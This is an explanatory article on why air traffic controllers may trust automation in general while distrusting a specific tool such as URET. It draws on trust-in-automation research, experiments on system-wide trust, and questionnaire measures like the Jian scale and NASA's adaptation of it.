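# Air traffic controllers' trust in automation: why general trust can be high while trust in a particular tool is low

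## Air traffic control, its automated tools, and what trust means there

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart, and they get nearly all their information about the traffic through software. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to know how much controllers trust that software. There is no single answer because a controller may trust automation in general but have little trust in a particular tool.

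A controller can use a radar display and a flight-data system for a whole shift and never use a new conflict adviser on the same desk. Something close to this happened in the United States with the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET). URET predicts each flight's path, warns of conflicts (two aircraft due to come closer than the rules allow) and lets a controller test a route change before giving it to the pilot. MITRE, the research corporation that developed URET with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), installed a prototype at two control centres in 1996–97, and six centres had the production version by April 2002.

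For *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005) observed controllers using URET at four centres. The controllers used it to replace the paper strips on which they had tracked each flight. They made little use of it for planning and evaluating trajectories, one of its main functions.

Some of this may have been distrust, but the training may also have played a part. Corker and colleagues also watched the URET training, which covered how to operate the tool but not how it should fit into the controllers' existing work. Controllers who have never learned when to plan with a tool may well not plan with it, even if they think it is accurate. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of the job.

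### What an en-route controller does

En-route controllers, also called area controllers, handle flights between airports, during the climb, cruise and first part of the descent. They work in three-dimensional blocks of airspace called sectors (NATS, 2015). London's en-route airspace has 32 basic sectors, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026). NATS, the company that runs en-route control in the UK, merges sectors to balance the workload, so between 5 and 15 merged groups are typically open at once. In each group, one tactical controller talks to the pilots, often alongside a planning controller who agrees with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave.

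The tactical controller issues clearances, which are authorisations or instructions to a pilot, such as to fly a heading, go direct to a waypoint, climb to a level or change speed. In the airspace NATS describes, any two aircraft must stay at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or five nautical miles apart horizontally. NATS gives 500 knots as the upper end of aircraft's speed over the ground there. At that speed, an aircraft covers five nautical miles in 36 seconds, and two aircraft flying straight at each other close the same gap in 18 seconds.

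Before an aircraft crosses into the next sector, the controllers on either side agree on the conditions, such as its level and the point of transfer. They call this agreement a coordination. The first controller then tells the pilot to change to the next sector's radio frequency. In *Trustworthy AI*, a field study of two UK operations rooms, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) note that controllers consider it bad controlling to deliver an aircraft differently from what was coordinated.

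Controllers spend most of their effort finding and solving conflicts. *The Area Controller*, an article on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary, describes the work as a loop in which the controller scans the traffic, plans solutions to any problems, issues the clearances and starts again. During the scan, the controller usually gives each aircraft a second or two and tries not to leave any unattended for more than a minute.

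SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* gives an example. A flight at about 32,000 feet wants to climb to 40,000. The planner sees that another aircraft is already at 40,000 feet and leaving the sector by the same point, so chooses 38,000 feet for the exit. A third aircraft will cross at 36,000, so the planner advises clearing the flight only to 34,000 for now. Minutes later, the tactical controller notices that the flight is climbing fast enough to get above the crossing traffic in time. The two controllers discuss it, the pilot confirms that the aircraft can maintain the rate, and the controller clears it to 38,000. That change depended on a judgement about one aircraft's climb and on the pilot's answer. Software working only from the flight plan and the clearances so far could easily have kept showing a problem at 36,000 feet.

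### From information to action

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines automation as any device or system that does all or part of a job a person used to do. By that definition the radar display is automation too, though few controllers would call it a "tool". The council's panel distinguished three functions that automation can take over: acquiring information, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The table arranges the controller's main tools by these functions. The look-ahead times for the three kinds of conflict warning come from SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* and vary between control centres.

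| Tool | Looks ahead | What the software does | What the controller still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and flight-data displays | Mostly the present | Combine radar and other signals into one picture, with level, speed and route | Finds conflicts, plans, instructs |
| Short-term conflict alert | 1–2 minutes | Warns that two aircraft are about to come too close | Assesses the situation at once and acts |
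| Tactical controller tool | Up to 5–8 minutes | Calculates how close two aircraft will pass and checks clearances | Chooses and issues the clearance |
| Medium-term conflict detection | Up to 20–30 minutes | Flags possible conflicts | Decides which ones matter and makes a plan |
| Resolution advisory | Same as the tool it belongs to | Suggests a change of heading, level or speed | Follows, alters or rejects the suggestion |
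| Arrival scheduling | Up to a scheduled point on the way in | Sets times and may suggest speeds | Gets each aircraft there on time |
| Controller–pilot data link | None | Sends a clearance to the cockpit as text | Chooses the clearance and handles the reply |

The short-term alert is a safety net for when other measures have failed. It works mainly from surveillance data and usually assumes that each aircraft will hold its present track. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's air-traffic modernisation partnership, the alert's designers have to keep false alerts down without losing the real ones. One SESAR prototype had a false-alert rate 15% lower than that of the system already in use.

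SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* classes medium-term detection as a controller tool and explicitly not as a safety net, because it aims to shift work from the tactical controller's last few minutes to an earlier, quieter time for the planner. Tools of this kind include URET, which looks 12 to 16 minutes ahead, and iFACTS, which NATS uses in London and which looks 18 minutes ahead. When such a tool flags a conflict, the planner has three proper responses: change how one of the aircraft enters or leaves the sector, pass the problem to the tactical controller, or ignore it because it will resolve without intervention.

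A resolution advisory is quite different from the alerts controllers already know, because it proposes a solution instead of only describing the problem. It might suggest, for instance, that one aircraft turn ten degrees to the right. The FAA has tested such advisories with en-route controllers in simulation (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013, *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*). It is less clear how many controllers use them today. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the tools now in operation identify conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do, but SKYbrary lists advice as an optional feature of the tactical tool that depends on the local installation. Probably a few places have the feature and most do not.

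Hunt (2013) describes a separate difficulty with arrival scheduling in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*. Unlike a conflict alert, which is either right or wrong, a predicted arrival time can be slightly wrong and still good enough to use. It is almost always slightly wrong because the wind forecast is, so controllers have to judge how far off it is likely to be on a given day, and judge again when the weather changes.

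Data link lets controllers send clearances as text instead of by voice. SKYbrary's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* explains that a voice reply normally comes within seconds while a data link reply can take several minutes, so controllers use data link only when time is not critical. Radio remains available throughout, and the controller and the pilot decide which to use.

The National Research Council panel also defined a ten-level scale for the automation of decisions. At level 1 the computer gives no help in deciding. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. A conflict alert on its own is at the bottom of this scale, however sophisticated its calculations, because the controller still has to find the solution. A single resolution advisory is at level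 4. The panel wanted tasks with uncertain or risky outcomes to stay at the lower levels. It contrasted automatically handing an aircraft to another controller, which is predictable, with automatically sending a pilot a clearance, which the pilot may be unable to follow or may follow incorrectly.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a research system that plans for all the aircraft in a sector, simulates up to an hour ahead to check the plan, and issues the clearances itself. Its tests so far have been simplified simulations and walkthroughs with UK controllers.

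Errors can do more harm when a tool gives advice than when it only issues alerts. A false alert may take up a few seconds of the controller's attention, but a bad resolution advisory, if followed, can turn one of the two aircraft in a conflict into the path of a third. A controller can therefore reasonably be comfortable with alerts and wary of advice.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

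*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Controllers meet both conditions constantly. Winds differ from the forecast, pilots respond late, and the controller has to keep the aircraft apart whatever the software predicted. The question of trusting a tool arises only when the controller depends on it for something.

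Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the act itself. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with the other influences on behaviour, such as workload and operators' confidence in their own skill. They prefer a model in which beliefs about a tool shape an operator's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent use in a control room, where a quiet sector can fill up quickly.

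A tool's trustworthiness is how well it can do the job in the situation at hand, and it can vary a good deal within the same tool. SKYbrary warns that a tactical tool based purely on surveillance data is unreliable for climbing or descending aircraft, whose ground speed may change by more than 100 knots. The same tool is much more dependable for two aircraft in level cruise. Researchers call the match between a person's trust and the tool's trustworthiness "calibration".

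Reliance is behaviour, either acting on what a tool shows or leaving a task to it. It comes in degrees. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) report from their fieldwork, in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, that UK controllers learn in training never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision.

A controller can rely on a tool without trusting it. With 20 aircraft in a sector, there are 190 possible pairs, too many to keep comparing by eye. A controller who thinks the conflict detector is mediocre will probably still work from its warnings, but will double-check each one and keep looking for conflicts it has missed. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that controllers could not manage today's traffic without such tools. In their earlier study, one controller who was still using a conflict tool said that "at least half" of what it pointed out had never been a conflict, and that the skill lay in weeding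 out the spurious warnings.

Controllers can also trust a tool and not use it. A controller might have full confidence in the "what-if" function, which checks a proposed clearance against the rest of the traffic. But if three pilots called within half a minute while a conflict was developing, and setting up the check would take longer than solving the problem by eye, the controller would give one aircraft a turn over the radio without opening the function. Lee and See make the general point that operators may trust automation and intend to use it, but then lack the time to engage it or find that it is not worth the effort.

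In a NASA simulation of arrivals into Atlanta, Hunt found some evidence that operators' underlying attitude of trust was distinct from how they used the tools. This is one master's thesis on one task, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the definitions.

Acceptance can mean being willing to have a tool and use it, or being willing to follow a particular piece of its advice. People can accept a tool in the first sense for reasons that have little to do with trust. By the time URET was introduced, the FAA and the controllers' union had agreed on limited immunity for operational errors and on financial incentives for timely introduction. According to Corker and colleagues, controllers had also secured a way to put off any judgement of such tools' usefulness until the tools were in full operation. Controllers could therefore accept URET without committing to a view of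 how good its predictions were.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for two errors in how people rely on automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See give examples of both from other industries. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

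In air traffic control, a controller who took the absence of a warning from a surveillance-based tool as proof that a rapidly accelerating climb is clear would be misusing the tool. If a planner stopped looking at medium-term warnings altogether after too many spurious ones, that would be disuse. Ignoring a single warning is not disuse, because it is one of the planner's three proper responses. If half the warnings are spurious, a good controller will ignore many of them.

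European requirements for the short-term alert address both dangers. The ATM Master Plan's *Implement ground based safety nets* requires controllers to be trained before first use, with the aim of "an appropriate level of trust". They must understand that an alert needs immediate attention and know the situations in which the alert is less effective.

By these definitions, the URET controllers may well have shown disuse. Corker and colleagues cite earlier evaluations that credited the tool with cutting unwanted flying distance and helping controllers grant pilots' requests for route changes, so its planning functions seem to have had some value. Observing controllers at work cannot establish whether low trust kept them from using these functions, because trust is an attitude.

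## General trust in automation and trust in one tool

Suppose two controllers ignore URET's planning functions, one because she doubts the tool's predictions and the other because he doubts computers in general. A more accurate version of URET would probably persuade only the first to use them, so anyone trying to improve the tool needs to know which kind of distrust controllers have.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

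Researchers often use a model by Hoff and Bashir (2015) to separate general trust in automation from trust in one tool. In their review, *Trust in Automation*, they examined 101 papers, containing 127 studies, and sorted the reasons trust varies into three layers.

General trust, also called dispositional trust, is a person's overall tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as weather that makes the task harder, and internal ones, such as the person's workload or mood. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, point out that situational trust can change quickly and is difficult to observe. A controller who trusts a conflict detector on a calm morning may be much warier of it in the afternoon, when pilots are asking to leave their routes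 to avoid thunderstorms.

Learned trust is trust in one system, so it corresponds to tool-specific trust. Its initial part is what the person brings to the first session with the system, and its dynamic part changes during use. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) lists five kinds of information that can shape learned trust: the system's reputation, its purpose, how it works, how well it performs and what it looks like. A controller who has not yet used a tool has no first-hand experience of its performance, so its reputation probably matters a lot. Lee and See include gossip among the influences at this stage.

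People can also form a view of a system by watching it. Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026), in *Remotely seeing is believing*, showed about 80 people videos of systems such as self-driving cars working well or badly. The viewers' trust changed although they never encountered the systems in person. They could see one another's reactions on screen, so those reactions may have caused some of the change. This may make the study more relevant to a control room, where controllers sit next to colleagues who have opinions about the new software.

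### Trust in one function, and trust at one moment

A controller can trust some parts of a tool more than others. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust varies between the parts of a system. A controller whose trust has high functional specificity might trust URET's flight list completely, trust its warnings about aircraft in level cruise, and doubt its warnings about climbing aircraft. If functional specificity were low, the same controller would have one level of trust for the whole of URET.

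Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in what the system can do. A controller whose trust has high temporal specificity trusts an arrival-time prediction less when the wind forecast is poor, and trusts it as much as usual again when the forecast improves. With low temporal specificity, trust reflects only long-term changes.

People need information to judge how far to trust a particular tool, and designers sometimes remove it. Deirdre Bonini, who studied trust in controllers' work for a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin (2005), gives the example of radios. When two pilots called at once on an older set, the controller heard a squeal or buzz and knew they had missed a call. Newer multi-frequency systems select the strongest signal and suppress the rest. The sound is much better, but the controller no longer gets a cue that the radio is unreliable at that moment.

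Lee and See report that there does not seem to be a reliable relationship between general trust and specific trust. Their evidence comes from trust between people, though. For instance, employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on whether it seems fair and supportive. Trust in automation might work differently, and some experiments with machines do find a link.

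### Bonini's model of trust in controllers' work

Bonini built a model of trust specifically for controllers, after observing them at work and using questionnaires, interviews and focus groups. The model treats trust as a choice, a willingness to act on someone else's words, actions or decisions. This is closer to reliance than to the attitude that Lee and See call trust.

The model has three elements:

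- **Self** is the controller's self-confidence and general attitude towards other people and technology.
- **Belief** is the set of expectations by which the controller judges a particular colleague or tool. Bonini took competence to be the most important of these.
- **Control** is the procedures and the formal and informal rules that constrain how people deal with each other and with technology.

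General trust belongs under Self and tool-specific trust mostly under Belief. A controller can therefore trust technology in general and still think one tool does its job poorly. Control complicates this, since a controller may act on a tool's output largely because local procedure requires it.

To test parts of this, Bonini asked working French, Irish and Italian controllers what makes a colleague or a piece of technology competent, and turned their answers into scales running from the least to the most important characteristic. The most important characteristics varied between nationalities. Bonini then wrote ten short stories about a controller at work, varying the competence of the controller or the technology, and gave them to Irish and Italian controllers.

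Changing the competence described in a story had no significant effect on whether the controllers chose to trust. Their ratings of competence and trustworthiness rose and fell together, but someone who likes the sound of a tool may rate it highly on both. Bonini concluded that Self and Belief had some support and that Control in particular needed more research. The model helps show where the two kinds of trust could differ in a controller's work, but this test does not establish that they do.

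### An argument that the two can coexist

The case for expecting high general trust alongside low trust in one tool rests on three premises:

1. General trust summarises a person's experience with many familiar systems, most of which work well.
2. Trust in a particular tool depends increasingly on that tool's own record.
3. One bad tool barely moves the summary.

If these claims are true, a controller can come to distrust a poor tool after using it and still trust automation in general without being inconsistent.

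General trust seems to partly reflect experience. Lee and See describe a tradition in psychology that treats a person's general trust as an expectation built up from many diverse experiences. They also cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. But pilots also differ from students in other ways, including having chosen a job full of automation.

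Personality and culture also shape general trust. Miller and colleagues treat it as the joint product of such dispositions and a person's history with technology, so it is only partly a summary of experience. This weakens the premise but has little effect on the conclusion, because the part that comes from temperament is even less likely to change in response to one bad conflict detector.

I would worry more about which systems the summary covers.

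One common questionnaire measures general trust with questions about cash machines and cruise control. A controller could think highly of both without a settled view of software that predicts where aircraft will be in 15 minutes.

### How far trust in a tool follows its record

In a well-known experiment from 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant and report their trust after each of 60 trials over three days. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set out the model that came from this work:

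T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust on trial t, P is how well the system performed, F is whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random variation. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and the φ terms determine how much carries over from the previous trial. General trust is not in the equation, so it can enter only through a person's starting level of trust, whose influence fades if φ₁ is below 1. With φ₁ at 0.8, a value chosen for illustration, about 11% of that influence would remain after ten trials.

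But people do not weigh every event equally. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did a memory task with an automated adviser and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. The adviser's failures changed trust more than its successes did, and a failure lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong. By this pattern, a false alert would lower a controller's trust in a tool more if it led to an unnecessary and awkward turn than if the controller spotted and dismissed it.

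General trust probably still has some influence on trust in a particular system after people have seen what it can do. Lee and See hold that a person's predisposition matters most when the situation is ambiguous and less as a relationship progresses, but this claim again comes from research on people trusting people. Merritt and Ilgen (2008) studied trust in a machine by having students search X-ray images of luggage with an automated aid. Miller and colleagues cite this line of work for a positive association between general trust and trust in the specific system, both before and during use.

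Kraus et al. (2019) cite Merritt and Ilgen for the point that trust in a system is unstable early on and then settles. In their own study of automated driving, *The more you know*, malfunctions lowered trust only temporarily.

The experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests one way general trust affects initial trust in a particular tool. A humanoid household robot approached each participant twice. People with higher general trust were less anxious about the robot, which partly explained their higher initial trust in it. Two approaches gave participants very little evidence of how the robot performed, so the study cannot show how long the influence of general trust lasts. Laboratory sessions in general are a poor guide to how much of that influence remains after a controller has used a tool at work for a year.

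High general trust might even make a person quicker to lose trust in a bad tool. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale of complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on the scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Since one would expect complacent people to detect fewer failures, Lee and See suggest investigating whether highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

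Another possibility is that such people expect too much. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper measure belief in "perfect" automation with a questionnaire that includes the statement that an automated system that makes an error is broken. A controller who agreed with that could have very high general trust and still lose confidence in a new tool within a day.

### A worked example

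The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a controller's trust in a tool is an estimate of how often its alerts are correct. The controller starts with an estimate of 90%, weighted as if the tool had already given ten alerts and nine had been correct. The tool then gives 40 alerts, of which 20 are correct. The new estimate is (9 + 20) / (10 + 40), or 58%.

The table follows this controller and a colleague whose prior expectation, also worth ten observations, is only 70%.

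| Alerts so far | Correct | Estimate starting from 90% | Estimate starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 10 | 5 | 70% | 60% |
| 20 | 10 | 63% | 57% |
| 40 | 20 | 58% | 54% |

The two controllers begin 20 percentage points apart and end 4 points apart. Their different dispositions still have a small effect, but the tool's record now matters much more.

Suppose the first controller uses ten tools, including the new one, and their trust in the other nine stays at 90%. Their average trust across all ten is (9 × 90 + 58) / 10, or about 87%. The controller has lost about a third of their trust in the new tool but hardly any in automation as a whole.

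Different assumptions would change these figures a good deal. If the prior expectation were worth 100 observations instead of ten, the estimate after 40 alerts would still be 79%. If each false alert counted double, in line with the finding that failures weigh more than successes, it would be 41%. The average also depends on how much the new tool counts. If the tool handled the riskiest decisions, it might make up half of a controller's overall impression, and the average would be 74%.

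The assumption most open to challenge is that the other nine tools stay at 90%. A series of experiments has tested a very similar assumption.

### When one faulty aid lowers trust in the others

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. People seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system, which researchers call system-wide trust, rather than judge each aid on its own record, which they call component-specific trust.

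Taken literally, this would mean that a controller could not have high general trust alongside low trust in one tool. In the worked example, a controller with a single estimate for everything would put all ten tools at about 87%, trusting the nine good ones slightly too little and the bad one far too much.

Most later experiments found a milder effect. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews them and describes a "pull down", in which people lose trust in the faulty aid and, to a lesser extent, in the reliable ones. They still trust the faulty aid less than the others, but the gap is narrower than if they judged each aid separately.

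The effect has been hard to remove. Rice and Geels (2010) used more aids, replaced the two simultaneous tasks with one, and varied how much information and feedback people received, but system-wide trust persisted in almost every condition. Lopez and colleagues describe two other attempts. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) gave people feedback on every component's performance. This helped them tell the components apart, but the unreliable one still lowered trust in the reliable ones. Kluck and colleagues (2018) had people work with four drones, which differed in colour, size and wing shape for half the participants. Varying the drones' appearance did not change the effect, perhaps because they all did the same job.

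False alarms seem to spread distrust from one tool to others more than missed events do. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, gave participants eight gauges, each with an aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. Both kinds of error affected how participants used the perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect, both on acting on an aid's warnings and on accepting its silence as a sign that all was well. This result is worrying for air traffic control because controllers complain about spurious warnings from conflict detectors.

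Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, had people monitor two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone had low reliability, people trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable.

Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, found that distrust can spread between unrelated devices. They asked people online to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Trust in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screen fell nearly as much as trust in the masks. But passengers can't judge the landing gear on its own record, and they might reasonably take the masks' failure as a sign that the airline maintains its aircraft badly. A controller who has used a radar display for ten years is much better able to judge it separately.

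### Evidence that people can keep their trust separate

Lopez and colleagues report a contrasting result from Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiments. One of the plant's three subsystems occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly, and people's trust in one subsystem could change independently of their trust in the others.

Muir and Moray (1996), who also used a simulated plant, found an intermediate pattern in which distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. This finding would fit the coexistence argument very well if it were reliable. However, FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2021 attempt to repeat the study as failed, with data patterns inconsistent with the original. The entry does not mention the spread of distrust,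 so it is unclear whether that finding held up.

Lopez and colleagues then tried to design a system whose parts people would trust separately. In their experiment, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different voice for each room. Everything worked perfectly for the first 12 trials, but the living-room lights were only 60% reliable for the next 48.

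With four voices, trust in the living-room system fell from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale, and trust in the other rooms did not change significantly. With one voice, trust in the living-room system fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other three rooms rose from about 46 to between 63 and 68. The researchers count this as system-wide trust because ratings changed for rooms whose reliability had not changed. However, the rise suggests that distrust did not spread from the living room to the other rooms. Those rooms may have seemed better by comparison, or the students may have underrated their perfect record after only 12 trials and later corrected their ratings.

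The number of voices did not significantly affect how much the students used each system. Across both groups, students used the living-room system less once it became unreliable and the other systems more, although the increase came from the students with one voice. People can therefore distinguish between tools when choosing which to use, even when their trust ratings suggest they don't fully do so.

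### Where the argument would fail

The research on system-wide trust mostly measures trust in neighbouring aids rather than general trust. A controller might become suspicious of every tool on one workstation and still trust automation elsewhere. To test directly whether high general trust can coexist with low trust in one tool, researchers would have to measure controllers' general trust before and after they had used a bad tool for some time. The existing experiments give some idea of when the two are least likely to coexist.

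Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons why so many studies found system-wide trust. The first is that people had little freedom in how to use the automation, because they were short of time or also had another difficult task to do. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Rice and Geels found system-wide trust with a single task. The second is that most participants were students who had known the system for less than an hour. Only three of the studies ran over several days, and these are among the few that found component-specific trust.

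These two explanations make opposite predictions for a working controller. The time pressure of a busy sector should encourage system-wide trust, but years of experience with the same displays should discourage it. A trainee has the pressure without the experience, so seems the most likely to let one bad tool lower their trust in the others. The closest thing to a test on professionals is a study by Mator and Piper, who planned to put 16 experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator with four drones. One drone would make an error in some trials, and the pilots would then choose a drone for an attack. Mator and Piper were still collecting data when they wrote the slides that describe this design.

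A trainee's general trust may also be based on fewer systems. If the bad tool in the worked example were one of three instead of one of ten, the average would fall to 79%. A single serious failure could have a similar effect on an experienced controller if it made that tool count for far more than an equal share of the average.

Tools may depend on the same data. If a conflict detector keeps misjudging climbs because it relies on poor trajectory predictions, a "what-if" function that uses the same predictions will misjudge climbs too. A controller who has seen only one of them fail is then right to doubt both. Similarly, Lopez and colleagues argue that when a processing plant is safe only if every subsystem works, its designers may want operators to stop using all the subsystems once one becomes unreliable.

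## How the two kinds of trust are measured

To show that controllers trust automation in general but distrust a particular tool, researchers have to measure both kinds of trust, usually with questionnaires.

A questionnaire on general trust, often called a propensity-to-trust scale, measures trust in machines without naming a particular system. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) used a six-item scale on which people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements such as that they tend to trust machines. In a tool-specific questionnaire, people answer questions about one system, such as whether it is dependable or whether its output makes them suspicious.

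Questionnaires about automation in general can measure different attitudes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* tested ten new items on 475 people online and found that they formed two scales, one about using automation to lighten one's workload and one about monitoring it. Both were distinct from propensity to trust. A controller might welcome help with a heavy workload and still believe that machines need close watching, so whether their attitude to automation looks favourable depends partly on the questionnaire used.

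### The Jian scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how it was built. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped choose words connected with trust. Another 120 people rated how closely 96 of these words were related to trust or distrust. Then 30 people rated how similar the words were in all 435 pairs of the 30 most strongly related words. The researchers grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each group.

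The result was 12 statements about "the system". Five express distrust, for instance that the system is deceptive or that its actions will do harm. The other seven are positive, for instance that it is reliable or that the respondent is familiar with it.

The scale is hard to classify as a measure of either kind of trust. Its developers based it on people's feelings about automated systems in general, rather than about one they had used, but they did not intend it to measure a personality trait. Researchers usually ask people to answer it about a particular system, which makes it a measure of tool-specific trust.

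The scale also has weaknesses. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales note that the participants rated words, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the scale skews towards positive ratings, which could make a distrusted tool look more acceptable than it is.

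Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because the more closely people related a word to one, the less they related it to the other (a correlation of about −0.95). Later studies of their finished scale contradict this. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that their answers on the scale separated into two factors, trust and distrust. A single average score could therefore fail to show that a controller finds a tool reliable but is still wary of it.

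### NASA's adaptation and Hunt's experiment

In 2013, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center adapted the scale for air traffic management because they thought the original was unsuitable for this technology and for controllers (Mercer, Hunt and Martin, 2014, *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment*). They kept seven of the 12 items in a first simulation and eight in a second. According to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025), altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine the validation.

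Mercer and colleagues wanted a measure of underlying trust that would not respond much to temporary errors, such as those caused by a bad weather forecast. Yet in their instructions they asked controllers for their "current thoughts" about the automation, which seems to invite a momentary judgement.

Hunt used the first version in the simulation of arrivals into Atlanta. Four retired controllers worked in two teams, each with a high and a low sector and identical traffic. They had to deliver each arriving aircraft to a fixed point within 20 seconds of its scheduled time, a task known as metering, while managing departures and aircraft passing through. When they asked for a speed advisory, the software suggested a speed and showed how early or late the aircraft would be at that speed.

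The researchers made the software's predictions wrong in two ways. They set the error in the wind forecast to nominal, realistic, moderate or large. They also varied how far aircraft started their descents from the points the software assumed, with no error, a realistic error or a large one. They tested six combinations of these errors in two 55-minute runs each. After every run, controllers answered the trust questionnaire, which had the seven retained items plus one the researchers had added about feeling comfortable.

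Hunt measured reliance as the difference in knots between the speed the software advised and the speed the controller then gave the pilot. This difference was correlated with the delay the software was showing when the controller asked for advice, but only in the two conditions that combined realistic descent errors with moderate or large wind errors. Hunt concluded that controllers followed the software's output more closely in those conditions and otherwise kept to their own strategies. On this reading, their reliance had temporal specificity, because it changed as the tool's accuracy changed.

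However, the correlation measures reliance only indirectly. A controller would show no correlation whether they followed every advisory exactly or altered them all at random.

On a seven-point scale, controllers rated the positive trust statements an average of 3.9 points higher than the negative ones, so they seem to have trusted the automation fairly well. The error condition had no significant main effect on the ratings. The only clear change was in ratings of the positive statements when realistic descent errors were combined with large wind errors. Behaviour had shifted in two conditions and trust in only one, so Hunt concluded that the attitude of trust and the strategy for relying on the tool were related but distinct.

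The missing main effect is poor evidence that trust was stable, because in that analysis Hunt combined the positive and negative statements without reversing the negative ones. If a controller's confidence fell from 6 to 5 while their suspicion rose from 2 to 3, the average would stay at 4 despite the loss of trust. The loss would instead change the gap between the positive and negative ratings, and Hunt did find that this gap varied significantly between conditions.

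The sample was also only four controllers. One stopped using the speed advisories after the second run, and Hunt excluded that controller from every analysis. The degrees of freedom suggest that Hunt then treated each remaining controller's answers to each statement as a separate case, so the 15 cases for the five positive statements came from only three people.

The excluded controller complained that the tool was "jumping all over the place", even in runs where the researchers had added no errors. Hunt describes this as disuse and acknowledges that the same person may have used other parts of the automation well. If so, the analysis left out the study's best example of low trust in a particular tool.

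### A stable attitude or an insensitive scale?

Unchanged trust scores across all conditions could have meant that controllers blamed the weather forecast for the errors and kept their opinion of the tool. They could also have meant that controllers lost trust in the tool but the questionnaire didn't detect it.

Flat scores could count as either a failure or a success of the scale. Jian and colleagues, who developed it, expected ratings to fall as a system got worse, and proposed this as a test of the scale's validity. Mercer and colleagues, who adapted it, wanted scores that errors from outside the tool would hardly affect.

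There is good evidence that the original scale can detect large differences in trust. In one experiment in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 270 people online each read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed well or badly. Trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations lower for the systems that performed badly. However, the participants were not controllers, never used the systems and answered all 12 items, so the result does not establish that NASA's shortened version would detect a controller's gradual loss of trust.

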